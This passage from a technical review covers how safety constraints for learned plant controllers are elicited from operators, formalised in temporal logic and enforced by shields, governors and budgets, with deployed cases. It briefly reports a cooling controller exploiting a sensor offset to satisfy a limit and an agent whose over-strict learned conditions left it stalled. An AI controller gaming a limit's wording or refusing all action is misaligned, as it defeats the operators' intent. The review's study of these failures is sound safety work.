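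The inferred constraints also depend on the assumed reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. For example, a realistic penalty for cloudy water would explain the operator's caution with filter 4, but if the assumed reward omits that penalty, the program infers a constraint instead. Researchers usually avoid this ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward and looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the remaining behaviour. That assumption may not hold at a utility, which can measure its electricity bill but may not know how its operators weigh a complaint about brown water against an hour of overtime.

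The scale of the reward also matters. In the example of the dry evening, doubling all three rewards leaves their order unchanged but raises the expected share of evenings on which filter 4 runs flat out from 67 to 87 per cent. The program would then draw a stronger conclusion from the same ten evenings, only because the engineer assumed a more consistent operator.

Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so one exception or mistake in the log can prevent it from learning a real constraint. If the log includes one night when filter 4 ran at 95 per cent during a large fire, the method can't infer a limit of 80 per cent. An engineer could remove that night from the data, or add a measurement for large fires so that the limit applies only when there isn't one. Either solution requires someone who knows why that night was different.

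Combining several operators' logs has a similar effect, because it leaves only the constraints that every operator respected. Urbančič found large differences between people who had each practised for 200 attempts on the simulated crane. Some moved fast and accepted a large swing that needed delicate correction, while others were slower and more reliable. A constraint on swing that fits all their recordings would allow as much swing as the boldest operator did. That operator may have shown that this much swing is safe, or may just have been lucky, in which case the constraint is too loose.

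Finally, logs omit operators' reasons and anything the instruments don't measure. An operator may reduce the intake because the river has changed colour or a colleague has telephoned. Without that information, a program may attribute the reduction to whichever recorded quantity happened to change at the time, and the resulting false constraint could fit the log very well.

Records of results can help with some of these problems. Sammut describes work by Leech (1986) at a plant that turned uranium hexafluoride gas into pellets, where operators made many adjustments by feel and no expert understood the whole process. Leech related seven measurements to the plant's yield and found that only three mattered, then learned which control settings kept those three in a good range. The yield improved greatly. This approach can expose a superstition, because an adjustment that has no effect on the result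 is left out of the learned decision tree. But it needs examples of both good and bad results, and careful operators produce few bad results.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has concentrated on inferring constraints without examples of unsafe behaviour. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a program that learns from expert demonstrations how the system responds to actions. The program takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the actions slightly at random, and predicts the result. If the altered version would have earned a higher reward than the expert's, the program treats it as probably forbidden and trains the constraint accordingly.

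Zhang and colleagues prove that this reasoning is sound if the expert's behaviour is the best possible, the reward is known and the predictions are exact. Any better alternative must then break a constraint, or the expert would have chosen it. Operators' behaviour is not the best possible. If 85 per cent on filter 4 would be cheaper and equally safe, but the operator stays at 80 out of habit, the program will mark 85 as forbidden.

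In four simulated mazes, the areas the method inferred to be forbidden matched the real ones with an average overlap of 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method, ICSDICE, scored 0.425 even though it also received data that could include violations. For every method, the test marked the worst-scoring 15 per cent of positions as forbidden. It therefore measured how well each method identified the most suspicious positions more than how well it could decide where a limit lies.

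In five simulated robot tasks, policies trained with constraints from the new method violated the real constraints 35 to 97 per cent less often than policies trained with those from ICSDICE. In one task, the average fell from 82 violations per 1,000 steps to 15. At that rate, a plant controller that acts every five minutes would still violate its constraints more than four times a day.

Another experiment by the same researchers may be more useful to a utility. When they gave the program the form of the constraint and left out only one number, a single demonstration was often enough to estimate it. For one robot, the program estimated a limit of −2.98 when the true value was −3. For another, it estimated −2.05 instead of −3, probably because the demonstration was further from optimal. Operators can often describe the form of a limit, for example that filter 4 has a maximum flow after a storm,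 but struggle to give the figure. An interview could provide the form, and the log could provide an estimate of the figure.

Most of these benchmarks use demonstrations from other programs. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, recorded people steering simulated robots from a keyboard, with 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks. Their method, SafeQIL, doesn't produce an explicit constraint. It lowers the value of actions in states unlike those that people visited. The researchers compared it with VICRL, which does infer constraints, and with SAC, an ordinary learning method with no constraints. Each entry gives the average safety cost per attempt, where lower is better, followed by the reward:

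| Task | People | SAC | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 0 / 11.4 | 49 / 27.5 | 63 / 21.9 | 34 / 5.3 |
| Circle within boundaries | 0 / 24.3 | 392 / 58.8 | 5 / 26.3 | 29 / 27.1 |
| Press buttons | 0 / 14.1 | 299 / 19.5 | 35 / −14.1 | 70 / −3.8 |
| Push an object | 0 / 7.5 | 245 / 1.5 | 56 / −9.1 | 57 / −0.6 |

People completed every task with no safety cost, and no program came close to that in more than one task. VICRL did very well when the only constraint was a boundary. When the robot had to reach a goal past several hazards, VICRL had a higher safety cost than the unconstrained program. In the last two tasks, both safety methods reduced the safety cost but ended with negative rewards, so their restrictions had largely stopped them from doing the task. These results suggest that logs are a more promising source for boundaries, which resemble an operator's simple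 limits, than for constraints that depend on many objects or conditions at once.

All these methods need a known reward, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation of theirs. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe an alternative, CoCoRL, that learns from demonstrations with unknown rewards. It builds a convex set of safe behaviour, so anything between two safe points also counts as safe. If operators have run a filter safely at 60 and 80 per cent for different reasons, a controller may run it at 70. The method doesn't require guessing what the operators wanted, and it can offer safety guarantees if the convexity assumption holds. But a pump that is safe at 60 and 80 per cent of full speed may vibrate badly at 70, so engineers would have to choose the measurements carefully. A controller that stays within the set also can't test whether 85 per cent is safe.

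### Agents that read inherited records

Plants also have written records, such as shift notes and repair reports, which may contain the reasons that a log of commands leaves out. *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Tacit-FLE, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can use such records. The agent takes charge of an existing factory in a simulation derived from the game Factorio. The factory has a hidden fault, and the agent has old maintenance records, none of which contains the general rule it needs. For example, one record might show that machine B stopped when A failed, and another that C stopped when B failed. When C stops again, the agent should work out that A may be the cause.

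In the researchers' own system, OntoAct, a language model proposes general rules from the records, and a separate program checks that each rule has a valid form and cites its sources. During a repair, this second program also compares the model's explanations with current readings and blocks actions that violate a known condition. The strongest rival, IfR, keeps its rules as ordinary sentences. A wasted repair is one that didn't fix the fault:

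| Factory size | Faults repaired, OntoAct | Faults repaired, IfR | Wasted repairs per task, OntoAct | Wasted repairs per task, IfR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 79% | 64% | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Medium | 83% | 67% | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| Large | 90% | 65% | 1.6 | 17.8 |

With a stronger language model, OntoAct repaired the fault in all 36 medium-sized tasks. Agents can evidently piece together a rule that no single record contains. However, the researchers generated the records and the faults from the same specification, so they could make sure the records held the necessary clues. A real shift note may be as brief as "filter 4 playing up again, sorted". Finding a fault also differs from knowing what to avoid during normal operation.

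Another system in the comparison, NeSyC, repaired none of the faults. In a separate survival game, the conditions it had learned from records were so restrictive that they blocked its plans, and it kept waiting. A learned controller with too many inferred constraints could likewise have no permitted way to meet the demand for water.

OntoAct keeps the source of each rule, which would be valuable in a plant because an engineer could take the evidence back to the operators. Operators would find it hard to state their limit for filter 4 from memory, but they could more easily explain why it stayed below 80 per cent for three years and then ran at 95 per cent on one night in August. McDermott's experts supplied much of their missing knowledge when they saw a program's mistakes. Operators might do the same when shown a wrongly inferred constraint and the dates that led to it.

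## Writing the knowledge as constraints, and tests in simulation

Most elicitation methods produce a sentence, which a controller can't use directly. An engineer first has to decide which measurements the sentence refers to, put numbers on its vague words, and choose what happens when the controller picks an action that would break the rule. Someone should also check that the rule is right. Researchers have tested parts of this process in simulation, mostly with limits they chose themselves.

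### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose the operator at the water works says, "After a filter wash, I never start the second pump until turbidity has been low for ten minutes." Turbidity is the cloudiness of the water, which a meter measures by how much light the particles in it scatter. The second pump draws more water through the filters, and the sudden rise in flow can dislodge dirt from a filter that has just come back into service.

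The engineer first names the variables. Turbidity, T, comes from a meter at the filter's outlet, and "start" is one of the controller's own commands. "After a wash" is harder to define because no instrument shows it and the operator hasn't said when that period ends. She explains that the wash no longer matters once the second pump is running, so the engineer adds a memory variable, W, which becomes true when a wash ends and false when the second pump next starts.

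The engineer needs a number for "low." The operator calls 0.25 units fine and 0.35 too high, so they settle on 0.3. "Has been low" could refer to the average or to every reading. The operator says a single spike restarts the wait, so every reading must be low. Finally, the engineer asks for exceptions, and the operator says she would start the pump at once during a large fire. The controller can't detect fires, so someone in the control room will have to set a switch, F.

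In signal temporal logic, a language for conditions on measurements over time, the rule becomes

G [ (start ∧ W ∧ ¬F) → H[0,10] (T < 0.3) ]

G means "always", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and H[0,10] means "at every moment of the last ten minutes". The arrow means "only if" here, so when there is no fire, the pump may start after a wash only if turbidity has stayed below 0.3 for the last ten minutes.

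Simpler temporal logics measure time in steps rather than by a clock. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses one for a hot-water tank whose valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the formula requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for the next two steps. A ten-minute wait written this way would need about 600 terms.

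The operator's formula refers only to the past, so a controller can check it without predicting anything. But during a wash, the meter may sit in still water and read low, so a pump start two minutes after the wash could satisfy the formula when it shouldn't. The engineer can prevent this by recording turbidity as high whenever the filter is out of service.

Signal temporal logic also provides a margin, which measures how far the readings are from breaking the rule. At any one moment the margin is 0.3 − T. Since the rule covers every moment of the last ten minutes, the worst moment counts:

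margin = 0.3 − (highest turbidity in the last ten minutes)

Suppose the second pump started on two nights after these readings:

| Minutes before the start | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | +0.04 |
| Thursday | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.04 |

Monday's start was acceptable, but Thursday's broke the rule even though the average was only 0.24. On Thursday the pump should have started about five minutes later, once the spike was more than ten minutes old. If the meter's readings can be wrong by 0.05, neither result is reliable. A cautious engineer might then lower the threshold to 0.25, which would have delayed Monday's start too.

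### Translation by language models

Few engineers in a water utility can write such formulas, but a language model might help. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 sentences from software requirement documents, five times each, and checked all 450 formulas by hand. The models' first-try accuracy ranged from 63 to 83 per cent. All six have newer successors, so these figures probably understate current models' accuracy.

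The models handled "until" well, with 97 and 100 per cent of the formulas correct for two sentences that used it. But only 17 per cent were correct for a sentence that allowed manual override except under two conditions. A typical answer amounted to "if neither condition holds, override is allowed", which doesn't forbid override when one of them does. The same mistake with the second pump would produce "if turbidity has been low for ten minutes, the pump may start". That formula looks sensible but forbids nothing, so it would have allowed Thursday's start. Operators' rules are full of exceptions, so engineers should check for this mistake in particular.

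Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, found a related weakness using 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. An older model, GPT-4o, identified 98.5 per cent of the basic conditions the formulas should contain, but combined them correctly in only 49 of the 112 formulas. Operators who think aloud are similarly good at identifying conditions and weak at combining them.

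The researchers then had the model write each requirement as a tree of nested conditions, and used an ordinary program to turn the tree into a formula. This raised the number of correct formulas to 99, and experts corrected the other 13 within ten minutes by editing the trees. The remaining errors came from vague wording. For example, one requirement was that the system act "as soon as possible", which the model translated as "eventually", although the engineers had meant "at the next step".

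A better model may not solve this problem, because the sentence alone doesn't show which meaning the operator intended. *LTLGuard* (2026), which tests smaller language models, lists ambiguous requirements for which the program's formula differs from the expected one. Some scoring methods count every such difference as an error, even if the formula is a plausible reading of the requirement. This is appropriate for a plant, where the controller has to do what the operator meant.

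The operator probably can't read the formula, but she can judge examples. An engineer could show her Thursday's readings and ask whether the pump should have started. If her answer differs from the formula's result, either the formula is a bad translation of her rule or she forgot to mention an exception. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest a similar check with a tool that draws formulas as timelines.

### Penalties and budgets

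The simplest way to apply the rule to a learned controller is to subtract a penalty from its reward for each violation. In a common version, which Bloor and colleagues describe, the penalty grows with the size of the violation. For the second pump, it would be

penalty = β × max(0, highest turbidity in the last ten minutes − 0.3)

where the engineer chooses β. Suppose that starting the pump early saves £5 of electricity, and the reward is in pounds. Thursday's excess was 0.04, so with β at 100 the penalty is only 4 and the trained controller will start the pump. With β at 200 the penalty is 8 and the controller will wait. But it will still start early when the excess is 0.02, because that costs only 4.

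No value of β rules out the smallest violations. A fixed penalty for every violation would help, but only if it exceeds the most the controller could gain by breaking the rule. If the engineer makes the penalty very large to be safe, the controller may learn to leave the second pump off altogether.

A constrained decision process keeps the rule separate from the reward. The engineer defines a cost, C, that counts the violations in a run, and training looks for the policy π that solves

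maximise over π:  E[R]  subject to  E[C] ≤ d

where R is the total reward for the run and d is the budget. Many training methods do this by adjusting a penalty automatically. They raise it while the average cost is above the budget and lower it when the cost is below, so the engineer doesn't have to guess β.

Suppose a run is the period after one filter wash and the budget is 0.01 violations per run. If the works washes a filter every day, this allows three or four early starts a year. But the operator said "never", which means

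P(C > 0) = 0

A budget of 0.01 limits violations only on average, so any particular run can still contain one. Worse, if early starts save money, the policy with the highest reward will usually use the whole budget.

A budget of exactly zero does express "never". *SB-TRPO* (2025) explains that costs can't be negative, so one run's cost can't cancel another's, and the average can be zero only if the probability of a violation is zero. But an engineer can't confirm by testing that the probability is zero, because luck is as hard to rule out in tests as in operators' logs. Even 300 runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of almost one in a hundred.

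Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how bad the worst runs can be when only the average is limited. Five standard algorithms had trained simulated robots to move around hazards, with a budget of 25 for the average cost per run. Tetteh and Fleming ran each finished policy 100 times, and the worst tenth of runs had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

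Only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task kept even its average cost within the budget. Its average was 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. The results are therefore stronger evidence that standard algorithms exceed their budgets than that policies whose average cost is within budget are dangerous.

Where hazards were dense, the robots earned almost no reward as the penalties increased, yet their worst runs still reached more than five times the budget. But in two simulated running and hopping tasks, several methods kept the worst runs within budget without losing much reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this is possible when a policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. That is fairly encouraging for operators' rules, because an operator who has followed a rule for years while meeting demand has shown that such runs exist.

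### Shields and governors

A shield checks the controller's actions before they reach the plant. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two arrangements. In one, the shield gives the controller a list of permitted actions to choose from. In the other, the controller chooses freely and the shield replaces any unsafe choice. Either could keep the second pump off until turbidity had been low for ten minutes, however large the reward for starting it early. But a controller may never learn to avoid the actions that a shield replaces, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

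For some rules, a shield has to block actions that would lead to a violation only later. In Alshiekh and colleagues' example, the tank holds 100 litres, and up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres. Opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank, so the shield blocks opening it when the level is above 93 litres.

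A program, not the researchers, derived the number 93 by treating control as a game against a plant that always responds in the worst way the model allows. The program finds every state from which the plant could force a violation, then blocks the actions that might lead to those states.

The same reasoning can show what several operators' rules imply together. Suppose the reservoir must stay above two metres, and its level falls by a centimetre a minute while the second pump is off. The pump is off during a 20-minute wash, then while the water clears, which may take 30 minutes, and then for the ten-minute wait. The level falls by 60 centimetres in that hour, so a shield that enforces both rules would forbid washing a filter when the reservoir is below 2.6 metres. The operator may already avoid washing at such times without having connected the habit with the second pump.

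A shield can also correct a continuous quantity, such as a flow. One rule in *Shield Synthesis for Real* (2019) requires that, once the level of a water tank has fallen below 4, the outflow be zero and the inflow between 1 and 2 for the next three time units. If the controller requests an inflow of 0.5, the shield must replace it with a value between 1 and 2.

A reference governor does a similar job for setpoints. It sits between the controller that requests a setpoint and the ordinary loops that carry out the request. It predicts how the plant will respond and changes the setpoint if the response would break a limit. This suits the operator's rule about rust in the old main, which lets the flow rise by at most 50 litres a second in a quarter of an hour after a long spell of low flow. If the flow is 400 litres a second and the controller requests 600, the governor would pass on 450, then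 500 a quarter of an hour later, and so on.

Shields that plan ahead and governors that predict need accurate models. If the inflow to the tank can reach 3 litres a second but the model assumes a lower maximum, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and make the tank overflow.

### When no action is left

Like the limit on filter 4, the rule about the second pump can conflict with the reservoir's minimum level. Suppose a storm keeps turbidity at 0.34 all night after a filter wash, and the reservoir falls to two metres. Meeting the minimum level would then require starting the second pump, which the pump rule forbids.

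Alshiekh and colleagues' method can detect some conflicts in advance. If the rules are compatible with the model of the plant, the shield avoids every state that could lead to a dead end, so at least one permitted action always remains. If they are incompatible, the program can't construct a shield, and the engineer can take the conflict back to the operators before connecting the controller to anything. But the method detects only conflicts that can occur in the model. If the model assumes that water always clears within 30 minutes of a wash, the program will miss any conflict that arises when the storm keeps the water from clearing in that time.

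The controller therefore needs a fallback other than doing nothing, which would drain the reservoir. Ranking the rules in advance, as the kiln controller ranked its goals, would be better, but the operator also has to say how far each rule can be relaxed. She may say that she would start the pump at a turbidity of 0.34 to keep the reservoir above two metres, but wouldn't start it at 1.0 whatever the level. Her original "never" then becomes a soft limit of 0.3, which ranks below the reservoir's minimum level, and a hard limit of 1.0, which ranks above it. If turbidity stays above 1.0 while the reservoir keeps falling, the controller should alert a person early enough for them to find more water or reduce demand.

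### Checking the operator's rule

A rule can be wrong even if an engineer translates it perfectly and enforces it without exception. In the trade-magazine column *The Operations Key to Better Plant Performance*, McMillan and Weiner interview an engineer named Joe, who describes a control room where operators kept the controllers' outputs at certain values, either by hand or by setting tight limits. But the valves had no positioners, the devices that make a valve move to the requested position, so the output values were meaningless. One operator was proud of this method and kept using it even after Joe's team had tuned his equipment. When the operator went on holiday, his substitute used the automatic controls and pushed production past the previous limits.

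This is a single anecdote from the engineer whose work it vindicates, and it leaves open whether the extra production caused more wear. But it illustrates one way a rule can be wrong, since the operator's limits referred to a number that didn't represent what he thought it did.

Joe warns against dismissing what operators know. He describes another operator who understands the physics of his machines, attends technical conferences on his holidays, and solves problems that baffle his colleagues. Joe assumes that operators know more than he does, looks for the cause behind what they tell him, and asks whether they have ever tried an alternative.

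Physical calculations can help find that cause. Suppose the pipe between the filter and the turbidity meter holds 12,000 litres, and 20 litres a second flow through it before the second pump starts. Water then takes ten minutes to reach the meter. The operator may be waiting because the meter shows what left the filter ten minutes ago. If so, the right wait depends on the flow, and five minutes would be enough at 40 litres a second. The calculation supports her rule and shows when it would be too strict or too lax.

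Engineers can also replay the plant's records and count how often the rule would have blocked what operators did. Suppose two years of records contain 365 washes, and the second pump started too early after 22 of them. Three of those early starts were during fires, when the rule allows them. If cloudy water reached the town after 11 of the other 19, but after only 4 of the 343 starts that weren't early, the rule seems to protect the town's water. If cloudy water was equally rare in both groups, the engineer should ask more questions before making the rule a hard constraint.

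A simulator is needed because replay can't test a rule that operators have never broken. Replay also can't show what a learned controller would do after the rule blocked its first choice, since the records only show what happened after the operators' own actions.

### Hazard analysis, with and without operators

Engineers can also find limits by starting from what could go wrong instead of what an operator remembers. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the plant's design part by part with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For the pipe from filter 4, the team would ask what could cause more flow than the designers intended and what would happen then.

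System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed, concentrates on control decisions. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They draw the plant's control structure, then examine how each control action could contribute to a dangerous state. Finally, they look for the reasons this might happen and write constraints to prevent it. For "start the second pump", the analysis might include:

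| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it | The reservoir runs low |
| The controller takes it | The pump starts while someone is repairing it |
| Wrong time or order | The pump starts before a washed filter has cleared |
| Wrong duration | The pump keeps running after the reservoir is full |

The timing entry is the operator's rule. She hadn't mentioned the repair, perhaps because locking the switch is so routine.

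*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method for learned controllers, whose reasoning analysts can't inspect. It divides a task into phases and tests the controller in each under disturbances such as wind or faulty sensors. In the paper's simulation, a drone had to fly around a tree. The drone succeeded in every flight without wind, in 95 per cent of flights with a wind of 4.5 metres a second, and in 55 per cent at 9 metres a second. Even in the flights without wind, which all counted as successes, it sometimes came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum.

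The researchers concluded that the drone was safe in conditions close to its training, with winds up to 4.5 metres a second. The evidence for this is weak, because the test without wind had only 20 flights, and 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14 per cent. A failure rate of one in 20 would also be unacceptable for most decisions at a water works. Still, the method turned test results into a definite operating limit and showed where the controller needed more training.

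One could argue that engineers should derive every constraint from hazard analysis and leave out operators' rules. An analyst who works through every control action doesn't depend on anyone's memory, can consider states that no operator has seen, and must record a reason for each constraint. This process would probably eliminate superstitions about valves. The constraints would also remain when experienced operators retired.

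Hazard analysis, like work domain analysis, covers only what the analysts know to include. The table leads them to consider whether the pump could start too early, but it doesn't specify that "too early" means after less than ten minutes of clear water. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a task into phases relies heavily on expert knowledge, and that their method can't guarantee finding every dangerous scenario.

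The reply seems stronger for old plants with many local quirks, and the argument for analysis alone seems stronger for new plants that nobody has operated for long. In practice, operators can take part in the analysis, and a table of unsafe actions also works well as a list of questions for interviewing them.

### Limits in simulated grids and reactors

Recent simulations show what happens when a learned controller has to respect limits in something closer to a real plant. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, trained controllers for a small simulated electricity grid and tested them after a power line failed. The shield predicted the effect of each action one step ahead and blocked those that would overload a line. A third design added a higher-level policy that chose from a predefined set of safe switching actions.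 A loading of 1 is a line's limit, and each run lasted at most 200 steps:

| Controller | Steps before failure | Average peak loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Predefined actions and shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the time before failure but did not keep the lines within their limit, probably because a line failure can overload the grid before the controller acts. When the shield rejects an action, the controller does nothing instead, which doesn't relieve an existing overload. The third design did much better and rarely needed the shield. This suggests that learning which actions operators would consider in an emergency may be more useful than collecting only the actions they would forbid.

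The advantage largely disappeared on a bigger grid that was not used in training. Both the controller without a shield and the combined design lasted all 200 steps there, with peak loadings of 0.88 and 0.87. Malik's paper is an early draft that averages over only 20 runs in the line-failure test, so the figures in the table need confirmation.

*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof and colleagues, 2025) tested a reference governor on a simulated nuclear reactor cooled by molten salt. A learned controller planned the reactor's power and the maintenance of its two main pumps a month at a time. The governor then checked the power setpoints against three limits: at least 720 kilograms of coolant per second through the primary pump, at least 1,000 through the secondary pump, and at most 890 kelvin at one outlet of the heat exchanger.

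During a simulated year, the governor sometimes held the reactor below the power that the learned controller had planned. But in another demonstration, it approved a setpoint that broke the temperature limit. The governor's model, simplified for speed, slightly underestimated the temperature while the power was changing. Over the year, the model's average error in reactor power was below 1 per cent, but its largest errors also came during power changes. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that the plant will stay within a limit it approaches mainly during those changes.

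One remedy is to make the governor enforce a stricter limit than the real one, perhaps 885 kelvin instead of 890. Bloor and colleagues describe methods that calculate such safety margins, called backoffs, from the uncertainty in a model. An engineer who includes a backoff should record it separately from the operator's limit, because the operator may have already added a margin, and the two together would restrict the plant more than necessary.

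No operator supplied the limits in any of these control studies. Lim and colleagues chose to limit quantities that their model predicted well and that sensors could realistically measure, and they note that a real plant might need different limits. Malik's line limits came with the grid simulator, Tetteh and Fleming used the same budget of 25 for every task, and Alshiekh and colleagues invented the tank in their study. Researchers test programs that infer constraints from logs in a similar way, by hiding a constraint and checking whether the program finds it.

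These simulations therefore measure how well a program enforces limits that are correct and complete by definition. They don't show how many violations would remain if the limits came from interviews. A simulated water works could test this, much as the sugar factory tested what learners could explain. Researchers would build in some hidden hazards, let people run the works for several weeks, and collect their rules. They could then train one controller under those rules and another under limits from a hazard analysis, and count how often each caused damage through the hidden hazards.

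## Working plants: what deployed controllers and their rules show

In a working plant, unlike in most simulation studies, someone has to get the limits from the people who run it, and mistakes are discovered only once the equipment is running. Several companies have described how they obtained these limits. In some cases a program controls the plant directly. In others it advises an operator, who can refuse bad advice and so apply constraints that nobody had to write down.

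### From advice to control

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and operators checked the recommendations and carried them out. The operators learned some useful habits from it, such as spreading the load across more machines, but found that following the advice took too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that replaced it, which controls the equipment directly. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, discards those with uncertain predictions, and chooses among the rest.

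The operators' knowledge enters the system as a list of safety constraints they defined. The program checks each action against this list, and the local control system then checks it against its own constraints. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the older on-site rules then take over. Google also limited the program to a narrow operating range, giving up some possible savings. Gamble and Gao don't explain how the operators drew up their list or whether it had gaps.

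### Eighty-three constraints

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller account of a later trial in commercial buildings, carried out with Trane, which supplies building controls. A program ran the chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning, at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Handwritten rules had previously determined these settings.

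The facility managers had to supply the constraints. They could easily tell whether a situation broke a constraint, but found it very difficult to list all the constraints in advance, especially in mathematical form, which they had never needed to do before. After many discussions with them and with Trane, the team arrived at 59 constraints on the program's actions and 24 on the readings that followed. This is the best evidence from working equipment that experts recognise a violation more easily than they can state the rule, as the Dreyfus brothers' account of expertise would predict.

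The program first generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the 59 action constraints. Ten neural networks then predict the energy use and the highest or lowest value of each constrained reading over the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit u, the program keeps a combination only if

μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the networks' average prediction and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much they disagree. Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.6. If σ is 0.5, the total is 45.1 and the program discards the combination. If σ is 0.2, the total is 44.8 and the program keeps it. It therefore stays further from a limit when its predictions are less certain.

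The team would have accepted small violations of the 24 constraints on readings, but found it very hard to get anyone to say how large the penalty for a violation should be. MYCIN's developers had met the same reluctance among infectious disease specialists.

Most of the problems that Luo and colleagues report after start-up came from constraints that were too strict. Sometimes no permitted action was left, and the team had to work out which constraints conflicted and ask Trane to help correct them. The team also compared the program's actions with those taken under the old rules, and several times found that the old rules had produced actions the program was forbidden to take, because the managers' stated limits were stricter than the building's normal practice.

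Engineers soon notice a constraint that is too strict, because it stops the program or wastes energy every day, but a missing one has no effect until the program does something harmful, which might take years. These trials lasted only three months each, so they don't show that managers rarely forget a constraint. People were also watching closely, and either company could switch the program off. If a violation exceeded the tolerance, control returned to the old rules automatically, and someone at Trane then had to switch the program back on by hand.

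One limit shows why a constraint should specify which sensor to use. The supply water had to stay at or below 45 °F according to a sensor in the main pipe, but a chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher. The program learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still meet the limit. Applying the limit to the chiller's setpoint would have wasted energy or, if the sensors had differed in the other direction, made the water too warm.

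Experts' knowledge shaped the program in two other ways. To protect the chillers, the program must not switch them on and off more than once every two hours, so anyone who turns one off has to be sure the others can provide enough cooling for that long. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team wrote rules by hand for how many chillers to run and let the program learn the rest.

The team also tested the networks against what experts knew. They collected a few dozen relationships, for example that running two chillers when demand is low uses more power than running one, and checked whether the networks predicted them. Early versions failed badly, although their average prediction error looked good. The old rules had rarely varied some settings, so the networks had learned to ignore those settings. A water works could do the same test. If an operator knows that a sudden rise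 in flow makes the water cloudier, an engineer should distrust any model that predicts no change, particularly if a constraint depends on its forecasts.

### Two valves in Yokkaichi

In August 2020 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, began a trial at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible. The plant's existing automatic controls could not do this well enough.

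Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the program moved from advising operators to controlling the plant. Engineers trained it on a simulator, reviewed its behaviour, and retrained it if they found an action hard to explain. For six months, operators then read its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted. The recommendations they refused would have been a good source of missing constraints, but the article doesn't report how many there were or why operators refused them.

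The program then ran the column by itself for 35 days in early 2022, with no manual takeovers and no product that failed its specification. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that operators phoned a member of the plant's staff several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. These calls make the lack of takeovers weaker evidence that the operators were satisfied. But no harm seems to have followed, so they were probably reacting to something unfamiliar rather than to a real limit. Turning each call into a hard constraint might have forbidden the moves that saved steam.

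After a maintenance shutdown, Yokogawa installed a more stable version of the program in April 2022, using ENEOS's records of the program's behaviour. Yokogawa (2023) announced formal adoption after almost a year of operation, and by 2026 the program had been running the column for more than four years. It keeps the level within 5 per cent of the target, and the staff want to reach 2 per cent.

Rule-based limits restrict what the program can do, and the plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns remain active. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Neither company explains in its account who wrote the limits or whether anyone interviewed operators for them. Operators' knowledge clearly affected the project, but the limits may have come entirely from engineers.

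### A coal-fired unit

Ashraf, Dua and Debnath's *Domain Consistent Industrial Decarbonisation of Global Coal Power Plants* (2025) uses human judgement to set a single number. The researchers trained a model on 1,278 hourly averages from a 660 MW coal-fired unit to predict the unit's efficiency and its heat rate, which is the heat its turbine needs for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. They then searched for settings that improved the predicted result. Without further restrictions, the search produced combinations unlike the unit's normal operation, such as a steam pressure that did not match the air flow.

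To prevent this, they scaled each variable so that 0 was the lowest value in the data and 1 the highest. Variables that normally rise and fall together then had to stay close to each other:

|x′ᵢ − x′ᵢ₊₁| < τ

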